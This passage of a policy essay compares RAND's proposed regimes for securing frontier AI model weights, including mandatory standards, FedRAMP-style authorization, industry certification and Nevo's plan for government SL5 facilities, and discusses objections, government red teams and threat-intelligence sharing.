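A lab could improve on this without a new law. The security officer could give provisional approval, and an outside team that reports to the board could inspect the building within, say, 90 days. The lab could also tell its customers and competitors if the team refuses approval. It should keep construction records and photographs from before the walls are closed, because a government accreditor might need them later.

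### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues sketch three compliance regimes for AI and a looser form of cooperation. The ratings in the table are theirs:

| Option | Who runs it | How it enforces | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | Fines, suspension of training or deployment, public disclosure | High | High | High |
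| Authorization for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP | Loss of federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of labs | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Labs, with help from agencies | None | Low | Low | Low |

They do not recommend a single option for every situation. A government that expects AI to cause catastrophes might want mandatory standards, while one that sees moderate risks might prefer a lighter option.

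Under the mandatory regime, developers would register their models, and those above 10^26 training operations would face the strictest rules. They would report serious incidents within 72 hours and undergo inspections and government break-in tests. For the worst violations, fines might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, with a cap of perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. For a lab with $20 billion in revenue, the cap would be:

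$20 billion × 2% = $400 million  
($400 million − $10 million) ÷ $5 million a day = 78 days

After 78 days, the lab could stay insecure for the rest of the year at no further cost. Stopping a training run on 50,000 rented accelerators might cost $3.6 million a day, only slightly less than the daily fine, so a manager might reasonably prefer to pay the fine for a while. The power to suspend training is probably the stronger deterrent.

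The security targets also vary. The mandatory regime's performance standards aim for roughly RAND's Security Levels (SL) 3 and 4, even for the most capable models. The voluntary federal scheme would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data. No lab has reached SL5, but commercial models already run on Secret systems, so the government would have to phase in the requirement or stop using those models. Like FedRAMP, the voluntary scheme bases the required level on the government's data, a weakness that section 1513 of the 2026 defense act avoids.

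An industry consortium would know the technology best and could update its rules quickly. But its members would be judging their competitors, and each would have a reason to keep the rules cheap to follow. The payment card industry runs such a scheme. Researchers found that some of the scanning tools it relied on missed known flaws, so insecure companies sometimes received certificates.

### Whether to build the option early

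In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that the government should start preparing for SL5 before anyone knows whether labs will need it. He helped write the RAND report that defined SL5, and Mitch and colleagues thank him for strategic direction, so his proposal and theirs are not fully independent.

He argues for government action because a failure can harm people outside the company. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. A lab that spends heavily on preventing this also falls behind competitors that do not.

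Nevo wants the White House to coordinate a program lasting two to three years. Agencies would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, then build small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these could also house a model discovered to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

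He argues that developing these tools does not in itself slow AI down, because labs need not use them until the danger justifies it. The SL5 Task Force, with its six-month target for switching to SL5, takes a similar view. Neither proposal adequately accounts for how long checking takes. If accreditation alone takes 12 to 18 months, as contractors have reported for SCIFs, even a lab with a finished building would miss the six-month target. The government would also have to train accreditors and agree on the tests in advance.

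Some critics dismiss fears of catastrophe from AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called them "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023. Someone who agrees with him has little reason to spend tens of billions of dollars on SL5, although the risk of ordinary theft would still justify cheaper measures.

A wider group worries about cost and speed. Small defense contractors already describe the rules for classified work and cybersecurity as barriers to entry, and Mitch and colleagues warn that strict AI rules could likewise favor the richest labs or help competitors in China. Applying the rules only above a threshold of training computation would spare most small firms, but it would not help a new company trying to catch up with the leaders.

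The most serious objection is that power could become too concentrated. In their 2024 essay *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson opposed merging the leading labs' work into a single project, mainly for this reason. They also doubted that a merger would clearly improve security. Nevo does not propose a merger, but if only a few government-owned buildings could safely hold the best models, whoever controlled admission to them would have much of the same power.

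Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy would leave too few people to notice that a model was unsafe or that its owners were misusing it. This is a good reason to keep the weights secret without keeping everything else secret. A lab can store the weights in a guarded building and still publish its safety tests, let outside researchers query the model, and tell Congress what the model can do. Security officers tend to extend secrecy to related information, so a law that required SL5 should also specify what a lab must disclose.

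### What only the government can supply

The labs have asked the government for help. In March 2025 Anthropic urged it to speed up clearances for people in the AI industry and to set up classified and unclassified channels between labs and intelligence agencies. Mitch and colleagues cite OpenAI's proposals from the same month when they discuss clearances and a single federal contact for labs. These requests seem sincere, but they are also convenient for the labs because they ask for services rather than inspections.

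Labs cannot buy classified threat intelligence. A security company can tell a lab that someone is scanning its servers, but an intelligence agency may know that a foreign intelligence service has been ordered to get the weights by a certain date. One person from industry told RAND that the government shares too much technical detail, which companies can often get elsewhere, and too little of the broad assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. Agencies can write a "tearline", a declassified summary that leaves out the source, so that lab engineers without clearances can use the warning too.

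Government red teams, which imitate real attackers, can use classified knowledge of how foreign intelligence services work. They can also run longer tests: CISA's team once spent nearly 200 days testing one federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. Nevo would have the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. A test as long as CISA's would have to run across several of these quarterly exercises. The law also bars the CIA from police and internal security functions, so its role inside an American company would need careful limits.

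Government red teams are scarce. Defense Department red teams have long had trouble keeping staff, and CISA lost red team personnel in early 2025. Commercial testers should therefore find ordinary flaws, such as weak passwords, first, so that government testers do not have to look for them.

When someone suspects a theft, a lab can search its own logs and laptops, but only the government can get a warrant for an employee's home or compel a bank to show who has been paying that employee. The government can also punish people who have no contract with the lab. A lab can promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers, but a law that courts will enforce protects them better.

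If these roles are combined, labs may hesitate to let government testers in, because a bad result could lead to a fine. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises in which the testers work openly alongside the lab's defenders. Under their mandatory regime, however, the results of formal tests would go to the regulator, which would give labs a reason to keep the tests narrow. Congress could require labs to fix the flaws testers find and reserve fines for labs that hide flaws or leave them unfixed.
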